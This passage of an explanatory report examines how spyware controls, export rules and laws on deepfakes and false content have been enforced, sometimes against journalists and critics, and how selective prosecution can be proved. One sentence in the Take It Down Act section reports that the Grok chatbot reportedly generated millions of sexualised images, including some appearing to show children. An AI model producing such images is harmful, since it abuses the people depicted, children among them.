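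Dilian has since contradicted the government, stating in an Israeli court filing that he had sold Predator to the Greek authorities, according to Carassava (2026) in *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission*. He has an obvious motive to say so, because a sale to the state sounds more respectable than private espionage, but investigators could check his claim against contracts and bank transfers. A representative of Krikel, Lavranos's company, also admitted at the trial that he had given false testimony to parliament's 2022 inquiry, as HIAS's *The State of the Rule of Law in Greece Addendum II* records.

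The trial court sent the file back to prosecutors to look into more serious crimes, including espionage. In April the Supreme Court's chief prosecutor declined to reopen the main case, finding no sufficiently new facts. He had overseen EYP during part of the period under investigation, and the country's bar associations called for his resignation. Μουστάκα (2026) reported in *Στο αρχείο και πάλι η υπόθεση των υποκλοπών* that the prosecutor's office shelved the case again in November, after a complaint from an EYP officer.

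The four defendants' sentences are suspended during their appeal, which was still pending on 1 December, according to Dnews' *Σε απεργία «ποντάρει» το Μαξίμου για τη δίκη των υποκλοπών* (2026). Koukakis has taken his own case to the European Court of Human Rights. Eight people who say they were Predator targets are suing for €7.6 million. Their hearing is set for 7 April 2027, according to Ντάφλος's *Predator* (2026).

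Journalists who exposed the scandal have had to defend themselves in court. Grigoris Dimitriadis, a nephew of the prime minister and the aide who had supervised EYP, sued Koukakis for €350,000 over posts and interviews. In July 2026 an Athens court rejected the claim, his second against Koukakis. It found that the journalist had relied on identified sources and reasoned opinion, and that he did not have to wait for lengthy investigations to end before informing the public. The judge reportedly asked why Dimitriadis had sued reporters but not the people allegedly behind the surveillance (Simits, 2026, *Court rejects former prime ministerial aide’s second SLAPP against Predatorgate journalist*).

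Dimitriadis based his suits on his personal and professional reputation, not on the spyware ban, so they did not turn the ban against anyone. The ban could still create a problem for investigators, because researchers often have to keep samples of spyware to identify it on other phones, and Reuters' *Greek parliament approves spy operations reforms* describes the ban as covering possession as well as sale. A prosecutor who wanted to charge a researcher would still have to persuade a judge that the ban covers a laboratory sample.

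### American blacklists and American purchases

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put two Israeli companies, NSO and Candiru, on its Entity List, saying that foreign governments had used their spyware to target journalists, activists and others. American firms now needed a licence to supply NSO with goods, software or technology. The listing did not penalise the governments that had done the spying or forbid anyone to buy from NSO.

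The FBI bought NSO's Pegasus in 2019 and said it was only for testing. The New York Times reported in 2023 that, five days after the listing, a US government contractor had signed a deal for another NSO product, which locates phones. The FBI turned out to be the user, and said the contractor had misled it. If that is true, the FBI was careless rather than hypocritical, but an agency can hardly follow a blacklist if it doesn't know whose spyware it is using.

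President Biden's executive order of March 2023 barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a significant security risk to the United States, or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government. A company whose customers had spied on journalists could fail the second test. The order went further than the Greek law because it limited what the government itself could do. But it left the executive branch to decide which products were too risky, and a later president could revoke it.

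In September 2024 the immigration agency ICE signed a $2 million contract with the American branch of Paragon, an Israeli spyware maker. The Biden administration paused the contract within weeks to check whether it complied with the order.

In January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users, including journalists, that Paragon's spyware had targeted them. Citizen Lab later confirmed that the spyware had infected the phones of two European journalists. An Italian parliamentary committee found that Italy's security services had used the spyware on activists who help migrants, and considered this lawful. The committee found no evidence that the services had used it on Francesco Cancellato, an editor who had received one of WhatsApp's warnings. Paragon stopped supplying Italy.

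ICE lifted the pause at the end of August 2025, and the government published no assessment of how Paragon had passed the test. There are legitimate reasons to treat Paragon more leniently than NSO, since it had cut off a customer and an American investment firm had agreed to buy it. American ownership may reduce the risk of a foreign power using the software to spy on the United States, but it does not stop a customer from spying on a reporter. Without a published assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether officials applied the same standard to both companies.

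In December 2025 the Treasury lifted its Intellexa-related sanctions on Sara Hamou and two others, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from the business. Two months later an Athens court convicted her. Both decisions can be right, since the conviction concerned past conduct, but a short public explanation from the Treasury would have made that easier to judge.

### The export rule that caught security researchers

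International controls on spyware also affected people trying to make phones safer. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate export controls, added rules on "intrusion software". Activists had found European surveillance tools in the hands of repressive governments, and the members wanted to require licences for such sales.

To meet their definition, intrusion software had to avoid detection by a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal operation so that it would carry out instructions from outside. The members put controls on the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and on the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not control the software itself, which a victim might carry across a border on her phone.

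The control on knowledge was too broad. To prove that a phone has a security flaw, a researcher often writes a short program that exploits it. Such a program fits the definition because it defeats a protection and makes the phone follow her instructions. If she privately explained to a foreign manufacturer how the program worked, she could be exporting controlled knowledge. Published information was exempt, but researchers usually tell the manufacturer first so that it can fix the flaw before criminals use it.

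In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed to require licences for these exports to every country except Canada. Google warned that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew that year from a phone-hacking contest in Japan because of the legal complications. Such contests help manufacturers find flaws. After hundreds of critical comments, the department abandoned its draft and the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to change the text.

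In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted knowledge shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The disclosure exemption covers a researcher who explains a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it so that they can do so, but not one who sells the same information to a spyware company, which wants the flaw to stay open. The members also narrowed the control on software, which had covered tools that operate or communicate with intrusion software, to tools that command and control it.

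The original rule was a drafting mistake rather than a reversal. It did harm mainly through legal costs and caution, and the members corrected it after four years. But large companies with export lawyers led much of the opposition, and an independent researcher would have found the wait harder. Until the correction, a government that disliked her work could also have used the broad text to block it before publication.

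### Do the controls hurt spyware companies?

Even a badly enforced control can hurt spyware companies financially. NSO had about $500 million of debt when the United States blacklisted it, and the credit-rating agency Moody's warned soon afterwards that the company might default. In 2022 NSO cut about 100 jobs, replaced its chief executive and said it would focus on customers in NATO countries. At the WhatsApp trial in 2025, its new chief executive testified that it had lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024.

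The blacklist was not the only cause of NSO's troubles. The company had borrowed heavily before 2021, and in the summer of 2021 an international group of newspapers damaged its reputation by reporting on Pegasus targets. The damages also became a smaller burden once they were reduced. NSO was spending about $10 million a month, according to the testimony, so the jury's award would have equalled nearly 17 months of spending. The reduced award, about $4.4 million including compensation, equals less than two weeks.

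A German case is more direct evidence that export law can hurt a vendor. Prosecutors investigated the Munich company FinFisher over the sale of spyware to Turkey without a licence, after researchers found its spyware on a fake website aimed at Turkish opposition supporters. The company went into insolvency in 2022, and in 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers. The prosecutors had a clear rule to enforce and did not need to prove what the Turkish government had done with the software.

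But a government that loses one supplier can often find another. Google and Amnesty International reported in December 2025 that Intellexa was still in business despite American sanctions. A group of American investors became NSO's new owners that autumn. Bell reported the following June that Meta had accused NSO of still targeting WhatsApp users (*WhatsApp says spyware maker NSO Group is still targeting its users*, 2026), though WhatsApp could not prove it in court. Nobody has a reliable count of infections, so it is hard to tell whether these controls have reduced spying on journalists. Fewer detected infections could mean that the spyware had become harder to find.

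The best sign that controls can affect the governments that buy spyware came from Israel in November 2021, weeks after the United States listed NSO. According to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, the defence ministry cut the number of countries eligible to buy Israeli cyber tools from 102 to 37, leaving out Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Morocco and Mexico. American pressure is the most likely explanation for the timing. The excluded governments could still look for suppliers elsewhere, and the ministry could add countries back to the list.

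## How have laws on deepfakes and false content been used?

Unlike controls on spyware, which restrict a tool, laws on false content restrict what people may publish, so the officials who enforce them have to decide what is true. The older laws, against false information, can punish an untrue statement whether the speaker typed, said or drew it. Newer laws target synthetic media, meaning pictures, sound or video generated or altered with a computer. A deepfake is a realistic example, usually made with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did.

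Most of the documented prosecutions of journalists fall under the older laws, so they are only indirect evidence about laws on deepfakes. A court can often find out whether a clip is fake by locating the original recording or having experts examine the file, though it has no such method for deciding whether a general owed his promotion to favouritism. But the same police forces usually enforce both kinds of law, and a force that arrests reporters under one may do so under the other.

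### Pakistan's cybercrime law

Pakistan passed its Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA) in 2016. Global Voices' *Criminalized and silenced* traces the law to the government's response to a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar that killed 144 students and staff. In 2020 the government of Imran Khan's party, the PTI, issued stricter rules under the Act for removing online content. By mid-2025 the PTI was in opposition, and a Federal Investigation Agency official gave Global Voices data showing PECA cases against 83 PTI members.

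The Gazette of Pakistan's *Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) adds section 26A, which punishes anyone who intentionally spreads information that he "knows or has reason to believe to be false or fake" and that is likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine of 2 million rupees (about $7,000), or both. Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that the amendment does not define "fake or false". Under the words "has reason to believe", a reporter who honestly trusted her source could also be prosecuted if prosecutors think she should have doubted the source. The requirement that the information be likely to cause fear excludes little, since an accurate report of a bombing also frightens people.

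The amendment also created a Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority. Anyone aggrieved by false information can ask the authority to have it removed, and the authority must decide within 24 hours. The section does not require the authority to hear from whoever posted the material. The authority can also order platforms to take down content that goes against "the ideology of Pakistan", or false statements that damage anyone's reputation, specifically including judges, legislators and members of the armed forces.

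As safeguards, the authority must put its decisions in writing, one of its nine members must be a journalist, and people can appeal to a tribunal and then to the Supreme Court. But the federal government appoints the chair, five other members and the whole tribunal, and it can dismiss them for inefficiency. The authority must also follow the government's policy directives, and if anyone disputes whether a matter is one of policy, the government makes the final decision.

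The authority has been slow to start. The government named a first chairman, Islamabad's advocate general, in March 2026 (Dawn, *Ayaz Shaukat to head social media regulatory body*, 2026). In July the authority had not yet begun operating (Nasir, *Pakistan's New Social Media Regulator Still Has No Budget or Office*, 2026). The interior ministry appointed another chairman in October (Mahmood, *Azfar Ali Nasir appointed chairman of Pakistan’s social media regulatory authority*, 2026). In November the interior minister announced a plan to make platforms and major content creators register (Raza, *Pakistan plans registration for social media platforms and major content creators*, 2026). If the state could refuse or cancel a registration, registration would amount to a licence to publish.

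### Journalists and lawyers charged under PECA

The arrests under PECA have come instead from the new National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA) and its predecessor. In March 2025 the authorities arrested Farhan Mallick, founder of the online channel Raftar, and Waheed Murad, a reporter for Urdu News. According to *Is Pakistan's cybercrime law silencing dissent?* (Janjua, 2025), both had reported on the military, which most large Pakistani outlets avoid criticising. One accusation against Murad was that he had shared on Facebook an investigation into a general. Both men got bail. Murad maintains that officers seized him before they filed a case.

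Later cases follow a similar pattern. The NCCIA arrested the reporter Fakharur Rehman in April 2026, as one of nine people accused of spreading misleading information against state institutions, and a magistrate released him on bail within days (Dawn's *Islamabad court grants journalist Fakharur Rehman post-arrest bail in Peca case* (2026)). In June it arrested Sohrab Barkat over his YouTube reports on protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) in *Pakistani authorities detain journalist Sohrab Barkat again over reporting on Kashmir* (2026). In September it detained Muhammad Bilal Ghauri, who had commented on how a major general got a counterterrorism post (CPJ's *Pakistan detains journalist Muhammad Bilal Ghauri over commentary on security appointment* (2026)). Much commentary on an appointment is opinion, which nobody can prove false,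 though Ghauri may have got a fact wrong.

Two human rights lawyers, Imaan Mazari and her husband Hadi Ali Chattha, received the harshest sentences. Mazari had represented journalists charged under PECA. In January 2026 an Islamabad court convicted the couple over social media posts, with prison terms that Civicus Monitor puts at 17 years each. JURIST's *Pakistan human rights lawyers Imaan Mazari and Hadi Chattha sentenced* (2026) explains which posts the judge held to be false under section 26A. One said that the Baloch activist Mahrang Baloch was wrongly in jail, and another that the state had forcibly disappeared a man. A court can investigate whether a disappearance happened, but whether someone deserves to be in jail is partly a matter of opinion, and giving that opinion is part of a defence lawyer's job. The couple's other convictions, for glorifying a banned person and for cyberterrorism,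 did not depend on falsity.

The Supreme Court suspended these sentences on 17 September 2026 (Geo News, *SC suspends Imaan Mazari, husband's sentences in controversial tweets case*, 2026), but police arrested both lawyers again within hours (IANS, *Pakistan*, 2026). On 29 October an anti-terrorism court sentenced each of them to ten years over a 2024 confrontation with traffic police, who had put up barriers for a visiting English cricket team. They have appealed, arguing that their trial inside a prison was in effect secret (Mahmood, *Imaan Mazari, Hadi Chattha appeal 10-year sentences in IHC*, 2026). Because that case has nothing to do with false content, narrowing PECA would not have kept the couple out of prison.

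### The government's defence

False content is a real danger in Pakistan. During the military confrontation with India in May 2025, doctored pictures and recycled footage filled television and social media, according to Rehmat and Khattak (2026), in *Regulatory Repression of Freedom of Expression*. In April 2026 the interior minister told parliament that the authorities had registered 187 cases under the amended law. His ministry says the law doesn't apply to legitimate criticism or good-faith journalism, and that judges review every case, according to a summary in Digital Rights Foundation's *187 Cases Registered Under Amended PECA to Curb Digital Misinformation*.

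Section 26A contains no such exemption, so reporters depend on investigators to honour the minister's assurance. The law minister told Janjua that parliament's role is to legislate and the executive's duty is to check misuse. This offers little reassurance, because the agency making the arrests is part of the executive.

The figure of 187 does not distinguish journalists from hoaxers. Freedom Network, a Pakistani press-freedom group, documented 36 cases against 30 journalists in the government's first year, but its publications differ on which law was used. *From Bad To Worse* attributes 22 of the cases to PECA and 14 to the penal code, while Rehmat and Khattak put all 36 under PECA. The lower PECA figure, 22, is safer to use. These cases look more like selective enforcement than reversal, since nobody has shown that the officials behind them were spreading fakes themselves.

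Drafting these laws more narrowly might help journalists less than hoped, because a strict definition protects a defendant at trial and many cases never get that far. Nigeria's Cybercrime Act once made it a crime to publish false material online that caused annoyance. In February 2024 legislators narrowed the offence to knowing falsehoods meant to cause a breakdown of law and order or a threat to life. That May, police seized the reporter Daniel Ojukwu in Lagos and held him for days over an article on alleged corruption in the president's office, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *How Anti-Cybercrime Laws Are Being Weaponized to Repress Journalism* (2025). Another Nigerian case, against four journalists who had investigated a state polytechnic, lasted eleven months before a court dismissed it without hearing any evidence.

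### Arrests over doctored videos in India

Indian police have pursued people over manipulated videos of politicians without needing a deepfake law. During the 2024 general election, a clip appeared to show Amit Shah, the home minister, promising to end job and education quotas for disadvantaged castes. Somebody had made it by cutting and rejoining footage of a speech in which he promised to end quotas for Muslims. Reuters reported that May that police had arrested at least nine people over fake videos, six of them from the social media teams of the opposition Congress party. The Delhi police, who answer to Shah's ministry, arrested the best known of them, Arun Reddy, a national coordinator for Congress.

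The clip was false, and because the quotas affect hundreds of millions of voters, it would have been odd for police to ignore it. It is unclear whether they would have moved as quickly against the ruling party's supporters, and whether Reddy knew the clip was fake when he shared it.

The response to a harmless fake can depend on which politician it shows. Two videos from the same campaign each put a leader's face on a dancing figure. Prime Minister Narendra Modi reposted the one of him and said he had enjoyed it. When an anonymous user posted a similar video of Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal, who belongs to a rival party, police in her state demanded that the user reveal their identity.

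India now has rules specifically for synthetic media, which platforms have had to label since February 2026. Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36. That deadline is reasonable for a fake that could start a riot, but it leaves almost no time to challenge an order.

### South Korea's ban on election deepfakes

South Korea has gone further than requiring labels. Since January 2024, its election law has forbidden anyone to make or share realistic AI-generated video, images or sound for campaigning in the 90 days before an election, with a maximum penalty of seven years in prison. Labelling the fake as AI-generated is a defence only outside those 90 days. The ban has the merit that officials only have to decide whether someone used a realistic fake to campaign, not whether its message is true.

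In February 2024 a short video circulated in which President Yoon Suk Yeol seemed to confess that he had ruined the country. Its maker had rearranged words from one of Yoon's campaign speeches and described the confession as imaginary in the title. The communications standards regulator ordered platforms to block the video, and police investigated the maker for defamation after a complaint from Yoon's party.

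The maker edited the speech by conventional means, and the authorities relied on content rules and defamation law rather than the new ban, although many people cite this as a deepfake case. A satirist who made the same joke with AI a few weeks before an election could also have faced the ban, even with a clear label. The authorities had one fair point, which is that viewers who receive a copy without its title may not realise it is a joke.

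South Korea's election commission counted 388 violations of the ban on deepfakes in election campaigns before the general election of April 2024, and asked for the removal of more than 10,000 deepfakes before the presidential election of June 2025. AI tools had improved greatly in between, which probably explains much of the increase. The totals don't show how many of the items were satire.

### California and *Kohls v. Bonta*

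In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts videos under the name Mr Reagan, published a parody campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. In it, an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was a parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal, and in September he signed laws against election deepfakes. Kohls sued the same day.

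One law, AB 2839, let candidates, election officials and anyone who had received the material sue over materially deceptive fakes spread with malice around an election, if the fakes were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. Parody was lawful only with a label whose text was at least as large as any other text in the video. In Kohls's video, such a label would have filled the screen. The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label certain election fakes after users reported them.

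On 2 October 2024, Judge John Mendez of the federal district court in Sacramento blocked most of California's AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". California had a serious argument that a fake recording released two days before a vote can do its damage before the candidate can refute it, and that a libel verdict a year later will not change the result. Mendez accepted that the danger was real, but thought that candidates could answer false speech with more speech, and that existing law on defamation and misuse of a person's likeness covered the worst cases.

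In August 2025 Mendez struck down AB 2839 for violating the First Amendment. He also ruled that AB 2655 could not be enforced against the platforms that had challenged it, because the federal statute Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He therefore did not need to decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment.

California never punished Kohls, so the case is evidence of how officials could use such a law, not of how they did use it. The law's design was still worrying because it let a candidate sue over a fake that made her look foolish but allowed fakes that made her look heroic. Newsom's comments also make it hard to argue that the law targeted parody by accident.

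### The US Take It Down Act

Sexual deepfakes do much clearer harm than political parodies. In 2023 a classmate used AI to make nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and circulated them on Snapchat. Some stayed online for almost nine months, until a senator's office intervened. The number of such images has grown since. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot on X, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

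The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The Act also required platforms that host users' content to have a removal process in place by 19 May 2026.

To have an image removed, the person in it, or someone they have authorised, sends the platform a notice. The notice must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a brief statement that the sender believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual. If the notice is valid, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation from a platform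 that fails to comply. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith faces no liability.

The Act sets no penalty for a false notice and does not require the platform to notify the person who posted the image or to consider an appeal. Its criminal part exempts images of adults that are a matter of public concern, but the removal process has no such exemption. It could therefore be lawful to publish a photograph of police dragging away a topless protester, but a platform could still remove it after a notice.

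American copyright law is the nearest guide to what may happen. It too lets people demand removal by notice, but it gives more protection to the person who posted the material, who can object and can sue over a knowing misrepresentation. Even so, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield found in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) that nearly 30 percent of a large sample of copyright notices were of questionable validity. Many of these were probably careless rather than malicious, because companies send copyright notices automatically in huge numbers, whereas victims of sexual deepfakes mostly write their own.

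Politicians could also be tempted to misuse the Take It Down Act. Trump told Congress in March 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too", saying nobody was treated worse online. He may have been joking, and the Act covers only intimate images, so an ordinary critical news clip would not qualify. A platform that checks a notice can see this at once, but one that removes content first because checking costs more could take the clip down.

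Another worry is that the FTC, which enforces the Act's rules for platforms, may do so selectively. Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members two months before he signed the Act, so his own party's appointees decide which platforms to pursue. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image-based abuse, supported the criminal provisions but feared that the commission would go after the president's critics and spare his allies.

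Prosecutors were the first to use the Act. In April 2026 an Ohio man, James Strahler, pleaded guilty to crimes that included publishing AI-made sexual images, in what the Justice Department described as the first conviction under the new law. Shortly before the May deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to more than a dozen companies to remind them of their duties. The case against the removal process still rests on its design and on experience with copyright, not on a proven instance of a politician using it to suppress a news report. Such an instance would be hard to discover, because the Act does not require platforms to publish the notices they receive. The process helps victims immediately, which is a strong reason to repair it rather than abandon it.

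### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes also make it easier for politicians and others to dismiss a genuine recording once the public knows that anyone can fake one. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2019).

In April 2023 a political opponent released two recordings in which Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. The minister called them fabricated. Independent experts consulted by the news site Rest of World judged the second recording authentic but could not determine whether the first was. In September 2025 Trump suggested that a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI, although his staff had already explained it as maintenance work. He added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll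 have to just blame AI".

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of a real scandal involving a politician, then read an invented response from him. When participants had read about the scandal in text, the false claim raised support for him among supporters of both parties, and helped him more than apologising or staying silent. It made little difference when they had watched the scandal on video. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video became common, so false claims about video may be more effective today.

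Vaccari and Chadwick, in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. Just over a third of those who saw a deceptive excerpt were unsure whether it was real, compared with just over a quarter of those who saw the full version, which revealed the trick. The uncertain viewers also trusted news on social media less. In two experiments by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), warning people about deepfakes did not help them spot fakes but made them more likely to think real political videos were false.

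A removal law could make it more useful for a politician to falsely claim that a real recording is fake. If he only makes the claim at a press conference, the recording stays online and reporters can keep examining it. If he can also complain to a regulator, he may get it taken down before they finish. Pakistan's authority has 24 hours to rule on such a complaint. The experts who examined the Tamil Nadu recordings had no legal deadline, and they could authenticate only one of the two.

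## How can selective enforcement be proved, and how common is it?

Numbers can help prove selective enforcement. Suppose 10,000 people have broken a law against misleading synthetic media, and 200 of them are known critics of the government. If prosecutors charged 100 of the violators at random, they would charge about two critics.

If prosecutors instead charge 30 critics, the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in a trillion trillion. Critics who broke the law had a 15 percent risk of prosecution, about 21 times the risk of roughly 0.7 percent for everyone else who broke it. Something other than chance must explain the difference, but it need not be hostility, because prosecutors can choose only from the violators they know about.

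Critics are often easier to notice because they publish under their own names and have enemies who complain about them. Suppose the police learn of 2 percent of the other violators, or 196 people. The table shows how many critics would then face charges if prosecutors chose at random from those known to the police.

| Share of critics' violations that the police learn of | Critics known to the police | Critics expected among 100 prosecutions |
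|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 2 |
| 20% | 40 | 17 |
| 42% | 84 | 30 |

Thirty prosecutions of critics would still be far too many if critics were ten times as visible as other people, but exactly what one would expect from a fair prosecutor if they were 21 times as visible. To tell these situations apart, one has to know how each case reached the police. Complaints make this harder, because if the government's supporters file most of them, critics will end up in court more often even when the police treat every complaint alike. It then helps to check what the police did with complaints against the government's friends.

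David Wayte, the defendant in *Wayte v. United States* (1985), had refused to register for the military draft and had written to officials to tell them so. Hundreds of thousands of other men had not registered either, but the government prosecuted only those who had reported themselves or been reported by others. Vocal objectors were therefore much more likely to face charges. The Supreme Court still ruled against Wayte, partly because the government had not prosecuted people who criticised registration without admitting that they had broken the law.

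Normal-looking totals can also hide abuse. If only two of the 100 people prosecutors charge are critics, nothing seems wrong, but one of the two might be the editor a minister wanted to silence. Statistics are good at revealing a policy of targeting critics, but they can easily miss a single case like this.

### What the trackers count

For most laws, nobody knows how many people have broken them, so researchers collect the cases they can find. LEXOTA, a tracker run by civil-society organisations, covers government action against online disinformation in 48 sub-Saharan African countries. The organisations assess each law and enforcement action against a framework drawn from human rights treaties. Global Partners Digital (2023), one of these organisations, reviewed the 80 enforcement actions then in the tracker and judged that nearly 75 percent had questionable aims.

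Of the 80 actions, 38 were against journalists and news outlets, 15 against activists and seven against political opponents. Together these make up 75 percent, so the headline figure may largely reflect who the targets were. If so, it is weak evidence of motive, since a journalist can also spread a dangerous falsehood. Global Partners Digital also says that many of the targets had not shared anything demonstrably false, which is better evidence, but it acknowledges that details of the incidents are often missing.

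The sample probably also over-represents abuse. When police arrest a journalist, colleagues and press-freedom groups publicise it, but the arrest of a villager over a vaccine hoax may never reach a newspaper. Like the police in the invented example, the trackers can only choose from the cases they hear about.

Some of LEXOTA's cases are persuasive on their own. In January 2021 the Zimbabwean authorities arrested Hopewell Chin'ono, a journalist and activist, after he tweeted a story about police brutality. They used a provision on false information that the country's Supreme Court had struck down years earlier, and the High Court dismissed the case. A mistake became a less likely explanation in 2023, when another court convicted the activist Fadzayi Mahere under the same provision, after prosecutors argued that the Supreme Court had not yet tested it against the newer constitution.

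Only 21 of the 80 actions are known to have led to a penalty, so counting only convictions would miss most of the actions. In nine others, the authorities held people for an average of eight days and released them without charge, and in seven more they brought charges that later collapsed.

GIGA's study of South and Southeast Asia covers Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. Its researchers use news reports, archives and interviews, with help from local partners. They had coded more than 200 cases by mid-2023, and their article in Development and Cooperation, *Fighting the weaponisation of anti-fake news laws*, reports at least 239 from 2018 to 2024. That is about six a year for each country, which is surely an undercount because the six countries hold more than a quarter of the world's population.

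The total of 239 cases cannot show what share of enforcement is abusive, because the researchers set out to collect abuses. GIGA's *Anti-Fake News Lawfare Online Tracker* defines its subject as the "weaponised use" of these laws against journalists, academics and activists who criticise or oppose the government, so a fair prosecution of a hoaxer would not qualify. The researchers also report that officials often shield government supporters who spread falsehoods. Figures comparing the treatment of supporters and critics would be the most useful evidence, but the tracker includes only people whom officials pursued.

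The press-freedom group CPJ counts the journalists whom governments are holding because of their work at the start of 1 December each year. Its latest count, for 2025, is 330, as reported in *2025 journalist jailings remain stubbornly high; harsh prison conditions pervasive*. About 61 percent of them faced "anti-state" charges such as terrorism or taking foreign money, and nearly half had not been sentenced. Most of these cases therefore provide little evidence about technology bans in particular.

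CPJ's *Data Methodology and FAQs* says that staff confirm each case through at least two credible sources and revise old totals as they learn more. CPJ's *In record year, China, Israel, and Myanmar are world's leading jailers* first reported at least 361 prisoners for 2024, and CPJ now gives 384. The count covers a single day, 1 December, so it misses short detentions. It also missed Mario Guevara, whom the United States held for months in 2025 but deported before that date. CPJ has since begun to track every detention of at least 48 hours, which should reduce these omissions. But a list of journalists cannot show whether officials treated other people more leniently for the same conduct.

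Calculating a rate of abuse would require a record of all enforcement, including the fair cases, and of the violations that officials knew about and ignored. Officials who overlook a friendly politician's fake seldom record the decision. Pakistan has some of the needed figures, but the interior minister's total of cybercrime cases and Freedom Network's count of cases against journalists cover different periods and charges, so they can't be combined into a meaningful rate.

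The LEXOTA and GIGA trackers together record about 300 uses of false-information laws against journalists, activists, academics and political opponents, which is a minimum. Even if a third of these were fair, the misuse of such laws would be too frequent to dismiss as a few officers' mistakes, at least in the countries concerned. Whether misuse makes up 5 or 50 percent of enforcement is unknown. The trackers do not cover drone permits, export licences or spyware bans, for which the evidence consists of individual cases.

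### What American courts require

Yick Wo could prove discrimination in 1886 because San Francisco required permits, so the judges could compare the applications that were refused with those that were approved. Licensing schemes routinely produce records of who applied and who was refused, but a plain ban produces no comparable list because violators don't register.

Ah Sin, a Chinese subject, challenged a San Francisco ordinance against gambling tables in barricaded rooms, alleging that the authorities enforced it only against Chinese people. In 1905 the Supreme Court rejected his claim because he had not alleged that people who weren't Chinese were breaking the ordinance without being prosecuted.

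The U.S. Supreme Court relied on that ruling in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). Black defendants in California, charged with dealing crack cocaine, said that federal prosecutors had selected them by race. Their lawyers showed that the defendant was black in all 24 such cases that the local public defender's office had closed in 1991. They asked to see the prosecutors' files, but the Court refused. To win, defendants must prove that the prosecution policy had both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. Even to see the files, they must first produce some evidence that prosecutors spared similar people of other races. The majority reasoned that searching files takes prosecutors away from other work and may reveal their strategy.

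The justices disagreed about whom to compare the 24 defendants with. The majority cited figures showing that more than 90 percent of those sentenced for crack trafficking in 1994 were black. Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, objected that the court should consider who commits the crime, and these figures covered only people who had been convicted. He noted that 65 percent of people who had used crack were white, but only 4 percent of federal offenders convicted of trafficking it were. Stevens was right about the majority's figures, because biased prosecutors would also have produced lopsided conviction figures. His own comparison was also imperfect, since users are not necessarily dealers. Stevens agreed that the defendants had no right to the files, but thought the trial judge was entitled to demand an explanation.

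The U.S. Supreme Court applied the *Armstrong* rule again in *United States v. Bass* (2002), a death-penalty case. It overturned another order for disclosure because the defendant had not made the required showing about similar people. *Armstrong* and *Bass* concerned race, but in *Wayte* the Court had already applied the same general approach to a man who said the government had chosen to prosecute him because of his speech.

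A critic can also sue for damages after an arrest. Russell Bartlett did so after two officers arrested him at a winter sports festival in Alaska for disorderly conduct and resisting arrest. He said that after the arrest one of them, Sergeant Luis Nieves, taunted him for having refused to talk earlier. According to Willamette Law Online's *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court held that such claims generally fail if the police had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person had committed an offence.

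An exception applies to people who have objective evidence that the police did not arrest others who did the same thing without the same kind of speech. The Court gave the example of a vocal critic of the police who is arrested for jaywalking, which is common but rarely leads to arrest. Vague technology bans create many offences like this. If thousands of people post unlabelled face-swaps and only a satirist goes to jail, she is in much the same position as the jaywalker.

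The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024) made the exception easier to use. Sylvia Gonzalez, a new councillor in a small Texas town, had helped organise a petition to remove the city manager. After a council meeting, the petition turned up in her binder. A magistrate issued a warrant for her arrest for intentionally removing a government record, and she spent an evening in jail before the district attorney dropped the charge. She conceded that there had been probable cause, but she had reviewed ten years of the county's charges under the same law and found 215 felony indictments, typically over fake identity documents, and none for anything like taking a petition.

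The appeals court had required her to identify people who had mishandled a petition in the same way without being arrested. The Supreme Court ruled that this demanded too much. If nobody has ever been arrested for a kind of conduct, it is more likely that officers have let it pass before. The justices left the lower courts to decide whether her survey was strong enough evidence.

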